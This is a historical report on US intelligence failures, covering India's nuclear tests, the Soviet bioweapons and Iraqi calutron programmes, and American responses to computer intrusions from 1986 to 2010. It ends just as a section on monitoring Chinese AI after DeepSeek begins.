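Jeremiah put the mindset of analysts and policymakers first. They had assumed that Indian politicians, like many American ones, would drop the riskier promises in their manifesto once in office. They also could not see why India would give up economic benefits in order to test. This was mirror-imaging, and people outside the government did it too. Best quotes a respected scholar who wrote in *Foreign Affairs* after the election that the BJP was unlikely to antagonise the United States "by going openly nuclear". Jeremiah wanted the agencies to consult outside experts whenever a country went through a major political change, but in 1998 some of those experts would have repeated the mistake. His other proposal, that people argue against the prevailing view and test the alternative against the evidence, was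 probably the better remedy.

He said that human intelligence was seriously limited because the agencies now had to cover almost the whole world. A week later, the Christian Science Monitor's editorial *A Wake-up for the CIA* reported that he said the CIA had effectively no spies in India. His recorded answer was more cautious, and he deliberately avoided making it specific to India.

The agencies also collected far more satellite imagery than their analysts could examine, and Jeremiah compared the unexamined images to film on "the cutting room floor". He said one analyst was regularly assigned to watch for a test. For the review, he assigned ten analysts and three support staff to the problem for about five days, and they found things that might have suggested a test was coming. But hindsight helped them. Similar activity had gone on at the site for much of the decade, so an analyst in May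 1998 would have had to notice that the last few days were unusual.

Intelligence coverage of India also suffered because of how the agencies ranked subjects. Hostile "rogue states" got broad coverage whatever the issue, while a dangerous weapons programme in any other country had to compete for satellite coverage. Jeremiah recommended that such programmes compete on more even terms. He defended the analysts against a charge of complacency, saying they had reported a good deal on Indian nuclear matters but had looked for the signs they expected rather than for what India was doing.

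Richelson finds the official explanations for 1974 and 1998 "strikingly similar". Both times, India was a low intelligence priority and pictures went unexamined. Reforms had also moved slowly. A 1996 law gave the director more authority over collection priorities and created a deputy to manage the agencies as a group. The Senate did not confirm the first deputy, Joan Dempsey, until May 1998, partly because of a dispute with Congress over which new posts needed Senate approval. Tenet accepted all of Jeremiah's recommendations and told Dempsey to plan how to carry them out.

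But the causes differed more than the reviews suggest. In 1974 the White House did not much care whether India tested. By 1998 stopping the spread of nuclear weapons was one of the government's main aims, and the agencies had caught India preparing a test less than three years earlier. That success may have made them too confident of seeing the next one. India had also become harder to watch. A reporter asked Jeremiah how much of this was an American failure and how much was an Indian success in keeping a secret, and he answered "about equal".

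### How far more collection would have helped

In 1974 the agencies could have done much better with what they already had. Murata had named the desert in June 1972, Pinajian had noticed that scientists were missing from the research centre, and the agencies had photographs that no one had examined. A photo interpreter who spent a few days on Rajasthan might have found the site, although the public record doesn't show what was visible in the pictures. According to the 1972 estimate, drilling a vertical shaft for a device would probably take more than a year, which would have given satellites many chances to photograph the work, but the analysts thought India was more likely to use a cave, a tunnel or an old mine.

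Better human sources might have helped less. The agencies had several sources in early 1972, apparently including one connected to the prime minister's office, and this led to a series of predictions that got the date wrong. Until early 1974, even a perfectly placed agent could have reported only that preparations were under way and that Gandhi's advisers disagreed.

It is also unclear what Washington would have done with a warning. In 1972 American officials expected that visible pressure from the United States would make a test more likely. But the test had serious consequences. India lost much of the foreign technical help on which its civilian programme depended. By the mid-1970s American intelligence was reporting an active weapons programme in Pakistan, according to another collection from the National Security Archive. "Negligible" looks like a poor description of these consequences,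 even if Pakistan's prime minister had decided to pursue a weapon in early 1972, before India tested. The analysts were right that India would not soon have a force that could deter China. The reason they recorded for the low priority was good enough to justify not recruiting more agents, but not to justify ignoring the photographs.

In 1998 more satellite passes would probably have added little, because the Indians were planning around them. More people to read the imagery, or an analyst on duty that Sunday night, might have given the president a few hours' notice. Longer warning would have required a source among the handful of Indians who knew the plan, and the agencies could not have recruited one in the few weeks after the BJP took office. But they could have taken the party's manifesto seriously and moved some collection to India in March, which would have meant collecting less on other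 subjects.

Some critics told the Associated Press that a warning might have allowed American leaders to dissuade India, as they seemed to have done in 1995. Jeremiah disagreed. Rao's government had hesitated, but the BJP had promised to act. Its leaders also had a reason to hurry, because their previous government had fallen after 13 days. Pakistan's response is an imperfect comparison, since its government was under pressure to match India. The Pentagon (1998) told reporters that it had monitored Pakistan's test preparations "very, very closely" and that Clinton had been in contact with Sharif about five times in two weeks. Pakistan still tested its own devices on 28 May.

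## Soviet biological weapons and Iraqi calutrons: technologies written off as useless or obsolete

Western governments overlooked two large weapons programmes partly because they thought the technology was hardly worth having. The Soviet Union expanded its work on biological weapons, which spread disease among people, animals or crops, just as the United States was giving them up. Iraq built its uranium enrichment programme around the calutron, a machine that American engineers had abandoned after the Second World War. American officials never doubted that an Indian bomb would work, and they neglected India's programme partly because the country ranked low among their priorities. The Soviet Union and Iraq already worried Western governments, so low priority does not explain the neglect of their programmes.

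### The American renunciation and its effect on intelligence

President Nixon renounced biological weapons on 25 November 1969 and ordered the destruction of the American stockpile. A CIA assessment from that year informed his decision, according to Smithson's *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* (2025). The CIA thought the Soviet military was sceptical about such weapons because their effects were delayed and unpredictable and the general population was vulnerable to them. It believed the Soviet Union could retaliate with biological weapons but had strong political reasons not to use them first.

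Susan Wright, a historian of science, saw Nixon's decision as partly a compromise in which he gave up the weapons with "the least military utility" and kept the option of using herbicides and tear gas in Vietnam. In *Nuclear blindness*, Christopher Davis (1999) disputes that the weapons were useless. He writes that the American military had formally accepted seven biological agents for use, but that Nixon's declaration gave the impression that such weapons were uncontrollable and that the American programme had failed.

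Britain then proposed a treaty to ban biological weapons alone. The Soviet Union opposed the idea until 1971, as *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* recounts, and then helped negotiate the text. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It had no mandatory inspections or enforcement agency. *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* contrasts this weakness with the later treaty on chemical weapons. Governments had to find out for themselves whether others were complying, so the convention should have increased the demand for intelligence.

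Davis, who had worked on biological weapons for British defence intelligence, reports that Western governments transferred or retired the people who understood the technology, closed intelligence desks and cut budgets. In 1979 a senior British policy official called any biological threat "nebulous". Davis blames what he calls nuclear blindness, the mistaken belief that only the size of the explosion matters. He doesn't say how many analysts left, and no published count seems to exist. His own field was cut, so he had reason to feel strongly about it.

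The Defense Intelligence Agency's *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat*, a public report from 1986, by contrast, claims that the United States had monitored the Soviet programme for decades. Both accounts could be true if the agencies kept files on military sites they already suspected but had few people left who could recognise a new kind of site. American technical intelligence on the Soviet Union had developed to answer other questions. Smith, in *CIA's Analysis of Soviet Science and Technology*, describes it as the main tool for judging Soviet nuclear weapons and the missiles and aircraft that would deliver them.

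### Why the Soviet Union went the other way

The CIA's 1969 judgement may have been fairly accurate about Soviet commanders at the time. Smithson calls it "far off the mark", but she also writes that the commanders had come to see biological weapons as less important in the late 1960s, as Soviet nuclear forces grew.

Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist with good connections in the Kremlin, changed their minds by arguing that the Soviet Union should use the latest biotechnology to make weapons. In 1971 the Communist Party's Central Committee and the government approved a new programme in a secret decree. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, adds that Soviet biology was backward and that biologists decided to "play the military card" to bring genetic engineering into the country. An analyst who considered only what the army needed would have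 missed this motive.

In 1973 the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian biotechnology and drug organisation. Its main purpose was to hide weapons work that the Ministry of Defence had previously done only in its own institutes.

Soviet leaders did not believe that the United States had really given up biological weapons. According to Davis, they thought no government would be so foolish, and they regarded the convention as worthless. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) summarises a history of the Soviet programme by Leitenberg and Zilinskas, who argue that American operatives spread false stories of a secret American programme that continued after 1969. They say this may have led to a massive expansion of Soviet work on anthrax. If they are right, the officials who approved the deception had a specific reason to monitor the Soviet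 response.

### The outbreak at Sverdlovsk

An anthrax outbreak that began in April 1979 killed at least 68 people in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals. American agencies had long suspected that a military installation in the city, Compound 19, was doing research on biological weapons.

*U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001), a collection of declassified files, traces how the news reached Washington. In October, a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt briefly reported a germ accident. On 15 October the CIA circulated an émigré's account of 40 to 60 deaths, but found too little evidence to blame an illegal store of weapons. Early in 1980 newspapers published more details, and American analysts looked again at satellite pictures and intercepted signals from the previous spring. They found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound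 19, and of a visit to the city by the Soviet defence minister. The agencies had therefore held some evidence of the accident for months, but, as with the unexamined photographs of India in 1974, too few people had a reason to look at it.

By March 1980 most American agencies attributed the deaths to an accident at the military facility. Their view, set out in the Weapon and Space Systems Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk*, was that the amount of infectious material must have exceeded any peaceful need and that there was a "high probability" of an active weapons programme there. The State Department agreed that the accident involved weapons stocks but saw inadequate evidence of current production. Its dissent was reasonable, because a leak could have come from an old store.

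The Soviet government blamed the outbreak on infected meat. American analysts thought that nearly two months seemed too long for an outbreak caused by a single release into the air, so they proposed that the first victims had breathed in spores and that some of those who died later had eaten meat from contaminated cattle.

The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against biological weapons, to review the evidence. He was sceptical. Most of the sources were repeating what Soviet doctors had told them, and he saw no evidence of the intestinal form of the disease that infected meat would cause. An American professor who was living in Sverdlovsk at the time had noticed nothing unusual. Other scientists pointed out that the convention permits defensive research, which could also have caused an accident.

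In 1982 a Special National Intelligence Estimate concluded that the Soviet Union had supplied fungal toxins to its allies in Laos and Vietnam, where refugees had described a "yellow rain". Investigations, some of which involved Meselson, eventually found the charge unsubstantiated. This gave scientists who had followed the case some reason to doubt what the same agencies said about Sverdlovsk.

The argument lasted through the decade. In April 1988 Soviet doctors presented the meat explanation at meetings in Washington, Baltimore and Cambridge, Massachusetts, and Meselson called it "completely plausible and consistent" with what scientists knew about anthrax. American intelligence was following the debate closely, and two days after the first meeting Einsel (1988) briefed the deputy director of central intelligence in *Soviet Explanations of 1979 Anthrax Outbreak*. The next month the CIA issued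 a report subtitled "The Deception Continues".

Boris Yeltsin had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979. In February 1992, as president of Russia, he told President George H. W. Bush that an accident at a biological weapons installation had caused the outbreak. Meselson took a team to the city that June and again in August 1993. Meselson and colleagues' *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994) found that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone running south from the military facility, and that livestock had died farther along the same line. The line matched the wind direction shortly before the outbreak, and they concluded that anthrax had escaped from the facility.

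The analysts had been right about the source but partly wrong in their reasoning. Researchers rediscovered studies from the 1950s showing that people could fall ill weeks after breathing in spores, so a single release could explain the late deaths. The size of the release remained in dispute. Meselson's group estimated at most a gram, while the Defense Intelligence Agency had suggested as much as 10 kilograms in 1986. The 1980 assessment had inferred a weapons programme largely from the quantity released. If the lower estimate is right, that inference was weak, even though the programme existed.

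The declassified files contain regular reports on Sverdlovsk from the early 1980s, including one based on the accounts of two dentists who had heard about the deaths from doctors, but they do not show how many people were working on the subject. Much of the new attention went to what had happened in that one city in 1979, which was a poor way to discover a network of supposedly civilian institutes elsewhere. Wampler and Blanton judge that the Reagan administration's accusations, which Moscow denounced as propaganda, understated the problem.

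### What Pasechnik and Alibek revealed

Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989. He was the first high-level defector from the programme. In January 1991 a British and American team secretly made the first foreign visit to Biopreparat's sites. Kanatjan Alibekov, a senior deputy director of Biopreparat, defected to the United States in 1992 and became known as Ken Alibek. The Federation of American Scientists judged the programme the two men described to be by far the largest that any country had undertaken.

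The published staffing figures differ in their details.

| Part of the programme | Davis (1999) | Smithson (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Biopreparat | At least 50,000 people at 52 sites | About 30,000 in weapons work, at just under 40 sites |
| Ministry of Defence | About 15,000 | About 15,000 |
| Ministry of Agriculture | No figure | About 10,000 |
| Whole programme | At least 65,000, adding his two figures | About 65,000 |

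Both totals probably depend heavily on Alibek and other former insiders, so their similarity is weaker evidence than it looks. Davis's figure for Biopreparat also includes workshops, garages and cover operations. But even half the total would be a huge organisation for Western agencies to have missed. By comparison, Smithson estimates that Iraq's biological weapons programme employed about 500 people.

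Smithson, who interviewed more than a hundred scientists from the Soviet programme, describes how it kept its offensive purpose secret. New recruits were usually told that they would be studying disease. Those at the second level of secrecy were told that the work was a defence against an aggressive American programme. They learned that it was offensive only at the third level, and received details of particular weapons projects at the fourth. Few knew everything that their own institute did. A second-level scientist recruited by a Western agency would have honestly reported that the programme was defensive.

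The defectors' accounts had limits too. American officials concluded that Alibek exaggerated how much material the Soviet Union could produce, although later visits to plants such as the one at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan revealed a very large capacity. Zilinskas notes that even Biopreparat's managers were not cleared to know about the highest-level decisions, and that the official papers on those decisions remain secret. But Hoffman (2010) published some internal records from later years, which show that Soviet leaders debated how to maintain the cover-up while the United States and Britain were protesting.

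The defections may not have been the only possible source. An unsigned memorandum of September 1992 in the State Department's files describes Biopreparat from accounts its author had gathered over years from former Soviet citizens who had worked in the programme since the 1970s. The published summary does not include the dates of these accounts, so it is unclear whether anyone could have pieced the story together before 1989.

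Governments were slow to accept the new evidence. Davis writes that technical experts needed from 1989 to 1991 to persuade their leaders that the Soviet and Iraqi programmes were real and important. Yeltsin banned biological weapons work in 1992, but the American and British governments were still confronting Russia about it in 1993. When Davis wrote in 1999, Western experts had still not been able to visit some of the Russian Ministry of Defence's facilities.

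### Iraq's calutrons

Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope needed for a bomb. A calutron separates it by giving uranium atoms an electric charge and sending them through a magnetic field, which bends the path of the lighter atoms more sharply. The United States used calutrons to make uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. The machines were expensive and used enormous amounts of electricity, and American engineers later switched to other methods.

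Iraq's nuclear ambitions were well known, since Israel had bombed an Iraqi reactor at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, in 1981. But *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program* reported in 1991 that most experts had believed Iraq was trying to enrich uranium with centrifuges. Iraq was also developing centrifuges, though more slowly than calutrons. Every purchase of centrifuge parts that an agency discovered would have supported the experts' view and given them less reason to look for other methods.

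The Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* identifies two assumptions that helped the calutrons go undetected. Intelligence agencies believed that no country would choose such an outdated method, and that if one did, satellites and electronic surveillance would reveal so large a plant early. The second assumption made the first hard to correct, because analysts could take the lack of sightings as evidence that Iraq had no such plant, even if nobody had looked for one.

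Iraq put the project in buildings at Tuwaitha. The staff worried that Israel, which had already complained about the number of buildings there, would bomb the site again. A commentary in the Los Angeles Times (1991) suggested that American intelligence may have seen the work without recognising it, and credited a chance defector with exposing the calutrons after the 1991 Gulf War.

The ceasefire terms required Iraq to disclose its nuclear programme to the United Nations, but its first declaration was inaccurate and incomplete, according to a report that July in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. In June inspectors led by David Kay photographed trucks carrying calutron parts away from a military site while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. In *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, Jay Davis and David Kay (1992) estimated that the whole programme had employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000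 workers and might have cost $5–10 billion over a decade. They thought the calutron factory had put Iraq within 18 to 30 months of having enough material for a bomb.

At least one outsider, Gsponer, claims in *Iraq's calutrons* (2001) to have concluded in 1979 that Iraq intended to use calutrons. He did not write a report on this until 1995, four years after Iraq's programme was discovered, so his claim is hard to check.

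### The reforms of the 1990s

The CIA set up a Nonproliferation Center in 1991 to bring together intelligence work on the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and the missiles that could carry them. This gave the subject a permanent staff, which it had lacked after India's first nuclear test. But India surprised Washington again when it resumed nuclear testing in 1998.

Before 1991 the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, mostly visited sites that governments had declared. Its inspectors regularly visited the reactors at Tuwaitha but in practice could not enter the calutron buildings nearby. In 1992 the agency's board reaffirmed its right to demand special inspections of undeclared sites. The Additional Protocol, a model agreement from 1997, gives inspectors more information, wider access and the right to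 collect environmental samples in countries that accept it. Traces of enriched uranium in dust can reveal enrichment whichever method a country used, so inspectors there no longer have to guess the method.

Biological weapons got no comparable system, although experience in Iraq suggested that inspections could work. United Nations inspectors there had unusually strong powers, and Smithson credits them with forcing the government to admit that it had made biological weapons, despite its extensive efforts to hide them. Negotiators spent years on an inspection agreement for the Biological Weapons Convention, but the talks failed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft.

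### Mirror-imaging and concealment

Mirror-imaging, the assumption that others reason as you do, affected both cases. American engineers were right that calutrons were slow and expensive, but these drawbacks mattered less to Iraq, which had oil money and could not freely buy modern enrichment plants. In the Soviet case, both sides made the mistake. American officials had decided that biological weapons were of little use, and many in the West relaxed as if Moscow would agree. Soviet leaders valued the weapons and assumed that Washington was keeping them too.

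The agencies' main defence is that both states hid their programmes well. This defence is strong for the Soviet Union in the 1970s, because weapons laboratories look much like other laboratories from the air and the same equipment can make vaccines. In the allocation model's terms, each unit of effort had very low effectiveness, and a few more analysts in 1975 might have learned nothing about Biopreparat. But Davis writes that civilian work never made up much more than 15% of the activity at any Biopreparat site, so a specialist who compared the organisation's size with the drugs it produced might have become suspicious.

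The agencies' judgment is harder to defend after 1979, because the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak gave them strong evidence that the Soviet Union had kept weapons material after signing the Biological Weapons Convention. They needed specialists who could ask where else the work was going on.

Iraq did more to hide the purpose of its equipment than to hide the buildings. *Iraq's Efforts to Acquire Information about Nuclear Weapons* recounts how a visit by Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist, to an American national laboratory helped Iraq create a cover story for buying an accelerator for the calutron project. A civilian explanation was more believable because few people associated such equipment with bombs. The agencies had assumed that a calutron plant would be too large to miss, so concealment alone hardly explains why they missed it. In a few weeks, an engineer who knew the wartime American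 plants could have listed the magnets, power lines and buildings to look for. Photo interpreters could then have checked that list against pictures of Tuwaitha.

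## Computer intrusion, 1986 to 2010

The Soviet Union and Iraq had each hidden a large weapons programme that a well-placed spy or a good photograph might have revealed, but computer intrusion had no single programme to find. Computers spread through American offices and universities as civilian tools, and for years no intelligence agency had clear responsibility for dealing with break-ins. Attention grew in steps over more than two decades, usually after an incident that had done little lasting damage.

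Willis Ware, a computer scientist at RAND, had already urged the military to protect its new networks in 1967, according to Soldier Systems Daily (2025). *What Is a Cyber Warrior?* (Slayton, 2021) begins its history of American military cyber expertise in the same year.

### The 75-cent error

In August 1986 Clifford Stoll, an astronomer who helped run the computers at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California, found a 75-cent discrepancy in their accounts. Someone had created a user account with no billing address. Soon afterwards the National Computer Security Center, a branch of the NSA, reported that somebody at the laboratory had tried to break into one of the center's machines.

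*Stalking the Wily Hacker* (Stoll, 1988) describes how managers at the laboratory, which did no classified research, let the intruder in and watched him instead of locking him out. Staff attached printers to the incoming lines and recorded everything he typed. Over ten months they saw him attack about 450 computers, most of them at military bases and defence contractors, and get into more than 30. He searched the files for words such as "nuclear" and "norad", the North American air defence command. He relied more on patience than brilliance, and often got in by guessing obvious passwords.

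The intruder rarely stayed connected long enough for telephone technicians to trace him beyond a particular German city. Stoll's group therefore invented files about the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's missile defence programme, and left them where he would find them. He read them for more than an hour, and the technicians finished the trace. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Astronomer Snared Spy Ring* (1989) reported that in March 1989 West Germany announced the arrest of three hackers accused of selling military passwords and codes to the Soviets. Their customer was the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service.

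When Stoll first called the FBI, agents asked how much money the laboratory had lost and were unimpressed when he said 75 cents, according to Spyscape's *Cyber-Sleuth Cliff Stoll*. In an interview with Mckeeman (1992), *Cliff Stoll tells all*, he said that the CIA reacted immediately when he told it that the intruder was copying names from one of its computers, but that the FBI and the NSA were slower. He remembered the general attitude as "You've got a problem. Don't call us." The Department of Energy, which funded the laboratory, told him that he knew how to lock the door and had almost no chance of catching anyone. It also worried that Congress would investigate if it heard about the intrusion.

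Stoll's 1988 article describes the agencies more favourably. It lists Air Force investigators among those who exchanged information on the case, and praises the cooperation between system managers, technicians and network operators. Most organisations recognised that the break-ins were serious, but none had clear responsibility, and a common reply was that the problem was interesting "but it's not our bailiwick". The FBI became much more interested when new computer crime laws gave it grounds for a prosecution.

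A police agency with a backlog of fraud cases had some reason to put a 75-cent loss last, but that figure was only the size of a billing error. Stoll estimated that under California law the intruder owed more than $100,000 for computer time, network time and the cost of tracking him. Neither sum measured what a foreign intelligence service might learn. Each victim saw only a small part of that, and its loss was unlikely to justify an investigation unless someone added it to the others' losses.

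The intruder found little that was not already public. Stoll's most worrying example was a set of unclassified summaries of Army plans for nuclear, biological and chemical warfare in central Europe. The ease of the break-ins was more alarming than the material found. The intruder got into about 5% of the 220 computers he could reach by trying obvious names and passwords, and only five sites contacted the laboratory after noticing his attempts.

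### The Morris worm

In his May 1988 article, Stoll complained that news of security flaws and their remedies spread poorly, and asked for a central clearinghouse to receive reports, analyse them and distribute reliable solutions. That November Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. It overloaded several thousand machines on the Internet. The National Security Archive's *Fierce Domain Selected Documents* (2019) places the worm first among the critical moments it covers.

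Within weeks of the worm, the Defense Department's research agency funded a computer emergency response team at Carnegie Mellon University. The team was close to what Stoll had requested, and it gave victims somewhere to call. But it was meant to help with repairs, and it relied on victims to notice an intrusion and choose to report it. Victims had noticed the worm, which stole nothing, because their machines stopped working. They would have had no reason to call about a spy who copied files without disturbing anything.

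### More computers and fewer technologists

Between 1992 and 1996 the number of Internet users grew from one million to more than 58 million, according to *Security in Cyberspace* (1996), a statement by the minority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. Meanwhile, the American intelligence community was losing staff. Tenet later told the 9/11 Commission that it lost nearly one in four of its positions during the 1990s. By the middle of the decade the CIA had almost stopped recruiting analysts and case officers, and the NSA was hiring no new technologists. Zegart writes in an essay for the Hoover Institution that agencies cut staff through voluntary departures, so they did not choose which skills to lose.

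Tenet was defending his own record, and he gave no hiring figures for the NSA. But the commission's *Staff Statement 11* confirms that budgets were generally tight. It describes cuts from 1990 to 1996, followed by nearly flat budgets until 2000, which significantly reduced the number and training of analysts. A shortage of money cannot explain everything, though, because the agencies could still fund a subject they ranked highly. By Tenet's account, they tripled their spending on counterterrorism between 1990 and 1999.

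Tenet also said that for most of the decade Congress and the executive branch believed agencies could surge when a new threat appeared. A surge mostly moves existing staff, and an agency that has stopped hiring engineers has fewer to move. At the NSA, protecting other people's computers also had to compete for engineers with interception, the agency's main work. In another statement published by the CIA, Tenet said that a $3 trillion revolution in telecommunications had made it hard for the NSA to keep up with the volume and speed of modern communications.

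In 1996, staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations wrote that nobody could assess the threat reliably because intelligence agencies had collected and analysed so little and businesses had reported so little. The General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, cited a Pentagon estimate that intruders might have made 250,000 attempts to break into military networks in 1995, and that 65% had succeeded. According to the Minnesota Daily, only about one in 150 attempts was noticed and reported.

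Since almost nobody had noticed the attempts, the total was only a rough guess. The reporting rate matters more than the total. If each attempt had the same independent 1-in-150 chance of being reported, the chance that 100 attempts would produce no reports was (149/150)¹⁰⁰, or about 51%. Stoll had found a reporting rate of 1 or 2% a decade earlier, although he counted only sites that contacted his laboratory.

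The Senate staff proposed a national threat centre where experts from law enforcement, intelligence and the military would work with private companies. Nextgov's *House panel pitches U.S. center to fight cybercrime* (1996) reported the proposal, though its headline named the wrong chamber. The government did not create something similar until two years later, after a real intrusion.

### An exercise and three teenagers

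In June 1997 the Joint Chiefs of Staff held an unannounced exercise called Eligible Receiver, in which an NSA team played North Korean, Iranian and Cuban attackers. *Eligible Receiver 97* (Martelle 2018) describes how the team used ordinary equipment and tools available on the Internet to enter Pentagon networks and seriously disrupt military command. The team also showed that it could compromise civilian infrastructure. Keith Abernethy, who chose the team's targets, said that the defenders were "on the run" by the third day and that his side had done only about 30% of what it could have.

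The NSA clearly still employed people who understood intrusion, despite the hiring freeze. The defenders were less prepared. A Marine Corps general who observed the exercise reported that they had trouble telling a crime from a directed attack, so they could not easily decide whether the police or the military should respond.

Eight months later, officials faced the same difficulty in a real attack. In February 1998, intruders entered at least 11 military systems while the United States was sending marines to the Persian Gulf in a dispute over weapons inspections in Iraq. Some of the traffic came through a provider in the United Arab Emirates that was one of Iraq's few links to the Internet, and officials wondered whether Iraq was responsible. The deputy defence secretary, John Hamre, called it the most organised and systematic attack the Pentagon had yet seen. The systems were unclassified,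 but the military used them to manage and move its forces. According to the National Security Archive, after three weeks investigators identified two teenagers in California and an older teenager in Israel who was guiding them.

Stoll's group had made the opposite mistake when it assumed for a time that its intruder, a foreign spy, must be a student from the Berkeley campus. Both intruders used simple methods against badly protected machines, and those methods revealed little about who they were or whom they worked for.

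A 1999 briefing for the Joint Chiefs of Staff noted that the February intrusions, code-named Solar Sunrise, had confirmed the findings of the June exercise. The legal questions were still unresolved, and there was still no effective warning system.

The FBI set up the National Infrastructure Protection Center during the intrusions, and President Clinton formally authorised it in May 1998. By October 1999 it had 79 FBI employees and 28 representatives of other agencies, including the CIA. The Defense Department created its first joint task force for defending computer networks in December 1998, and the task force became fully operational in June 1999.

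Even then the armed services argued over control. The National Security Archive's *Joint Task Force Computer Network Defense 20 Years Later* (2019) shows that the Navy resisted giving the task force automatic authority over the systems of forces on alert, and objected to a draft charter that gave both top posts to Air Force officers. The exercise alone had not settled the dispute. Hack Curio's *They Now Know That the Horse Is Out of the Barn* credits Solar Sunrise and other intrusions with finally persuading more defence officials to accept central control. The other intrusions included Moonlight Maze, a long series of thefts in the late 1990s that investigators traced to Russia.

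The task force changed both its name and its parent command twice over the next few years. Public accounts give few budget figures, but an Army detachment for network operations at Fort Meade, the NSA's headquarters in Maryland, grew from about three dozen soldiers in 2000 to nearly 200 by 2008, according to Soldier Systems Daily.

### The breach of 2008

In 2008 someone at a base in the Middle East put an infected flash drive into a military laptop. Malicious code on the drive spread to a network run by US Central Command, and then undetected through classified and unclassified systems. The incident was secret until William Lynn, the deputy defence secretary, described it in *Defending a New Domain* (Lynn, 2010). He blamed a foreign intelligence agency and called the incident the most significant breach of American military computers ever.

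The Pentagon knew a great deal about intrusions by then. Lynn wrote that adversaries had taken thousands of files from American, allied and industry networks, including weapons blueprints. But in *Lynn: Cyberwarfare Extends Scope of Conflict*, a news report of a later talk, he said, "Up to that point, we did not think our classified networks could be penetrated." Carrying a flash drive from one network to another was enough to defeat the separation between them.

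Some of the troops who contained the worm doubted that spies had put it there. *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack* (Shachtman, 2010) reports that it was a variant of a fairly harmless program already three years old. Lynn conceded part of this, saying "It isn't the most capable threat, but that's the point" (Route Fifty, *The cyberattack that awakened the Pentagon*, 2010). The dispute affects how much the breach revealed about foreign governments. Either way, the classified networks were not safe, since a mediocre worm had reached them.

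In June 2009 Defense Secretary Robert Gates ordered the military's scattered task forces to merge into a single Cyber Command under a four-star officer. The command began work at Fort Meade in May 2010. Lynn wrote that one of the most important reasons for creating it was to connect network defence with signals intelligence, so that defenders could anticipate intrusions instead of waiting to find them. The Pentagon was also certifying three times as many security specialists a year as it had a few years earlier.

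In the news report *Lynn: Cyberspace is the New Domain of Warfare*, Lynn dated the Pentagon's focus on cyberdefence to the 2008 breach, but his own article mentions "ten years of concerted investment". The longer history fits the record better, because Gates was merging organisations created in response to earlier incidents. The breach probably made the rivalries between them harder to justify and raised the rank of the officer in charge.

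### Private networks and domestic law

Tracing a computer intruder required cooperation because the traffic ran through equipment that belonged to companies, universities and individual users, many of them American. American aircraft, by contrast, could collect Soviet bomb debris over the open Pacific without asking anyone. To trace one intruder, Stoll needed a court order and help from a commercial network operator, a telephone company and the German postal service. Some of the evidence was in the telephone bills of a defence contractor in Virginia, which listed hundreds of short calls the intruder had made through the company's modems.

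Companies that discovered a break-in had reasons to keep quiet. Stoll compared them to banks, which seldom discuss embezzlement because they do not want customers to know it is possible. In 1996, Senate staff wanted to give firms a way to report intrusions without frightening their customers. Until firms did so, an agency that read every report it received could still have a poor idea of how often intrusions happened.

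The law also strictly limits how American intelligence agencies collect information about people inside the United States, which now affects how they can watch domestic AI companies. A foreign intruder who connects through an American university looks like a domestic user until someone traces him. The FBI could do the tracing, but in 1998 its agents had to show specific facts connecting the records they wanted to a criminal investigation. While chasing the Solar Sunrise intruders, they were also asking every user of Harvard's affected computers for consent to copy those machines in full.

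These rules slowed investigators for good reason, since the same machines held innocent people's private mail. More analysts would not have helped much, because agencies needed the network owners' cooperation or new legal authority.

By 2010 the NSA's automatic defences covered the military's own networks. The Department of Homeland Security was responsible for helping to protect civilian government and commercial networks, and Lynn wrote that officials had "only just begun to broach" the question of using military defences on those networks. Intruders had already compromised sensitive weapons systems by attacking defence contractors. The government could watch its military networks closely, but it still depended on private companies for much of what it knew about other networks.

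### Many small incidents or one large one

Because the United States had dealt with repeated intrusions, its services already had trained people and a decade of experience when Gates ordered the merger in 2009, and they had at least partly settled their arguments about authority. The country also learned its early lessons without much damage. Stoll's intruder cost the laboratory about $100,000 in time and services, and the teenagers of 1998 exposed weaknesses that a hostile government could have exploited during a war.

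But officials often forgot what they had learned. Michael Vatis, the first director of the FBI's infrastructure centre, wrote in 2023 that the need for one body to coordinate all the agencies was a lesson that "seems to have to be relearned continually". Officials can easily treat a small incident as closed once investigators catch the student or teenager responsible.

The 1997 exercise came closest to a large incident, and it may have revealed more for the effort involved than anything else in the period. In a few days, and without a real enemy, it exposed the confusion over who should respond. The demonstration was convincing, but it took real intrusions to make the armed services accept a common task force.

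No catastrophic attack occurred in these years, so it is unclear whether the government would have learned more from one. Its response seems to have depended more on whose computers were involved than on the damage. The Morris worm mainly disrupted research and university machines, and it led to the creation of a response team at a university. Solar Sunrise affected systems that the military needed for a possible war with Iraq, and it helped prompt the creation of a task force within the year. The 2008 worm was an old and mediocre program, but it reached classified networks, and the Pentagon responded by creating a four-star command.

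## Watching Chinese AI before and after DeepSeek, 2017 to early 2026

In July 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to make China the world leader in artificial intelligence (AI) by 2030. American agencies could learn of this goal without spying, and over the next seven years they gave AI more and more space in their public reports. Yet when DeepSeek, a small Chinese company, released two unusually capable AI models in December 2024 and January 2025, senior officials in both the outgoing and incoming administrations said they were surprised.

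### Priorities on paper, 2019 to 2024

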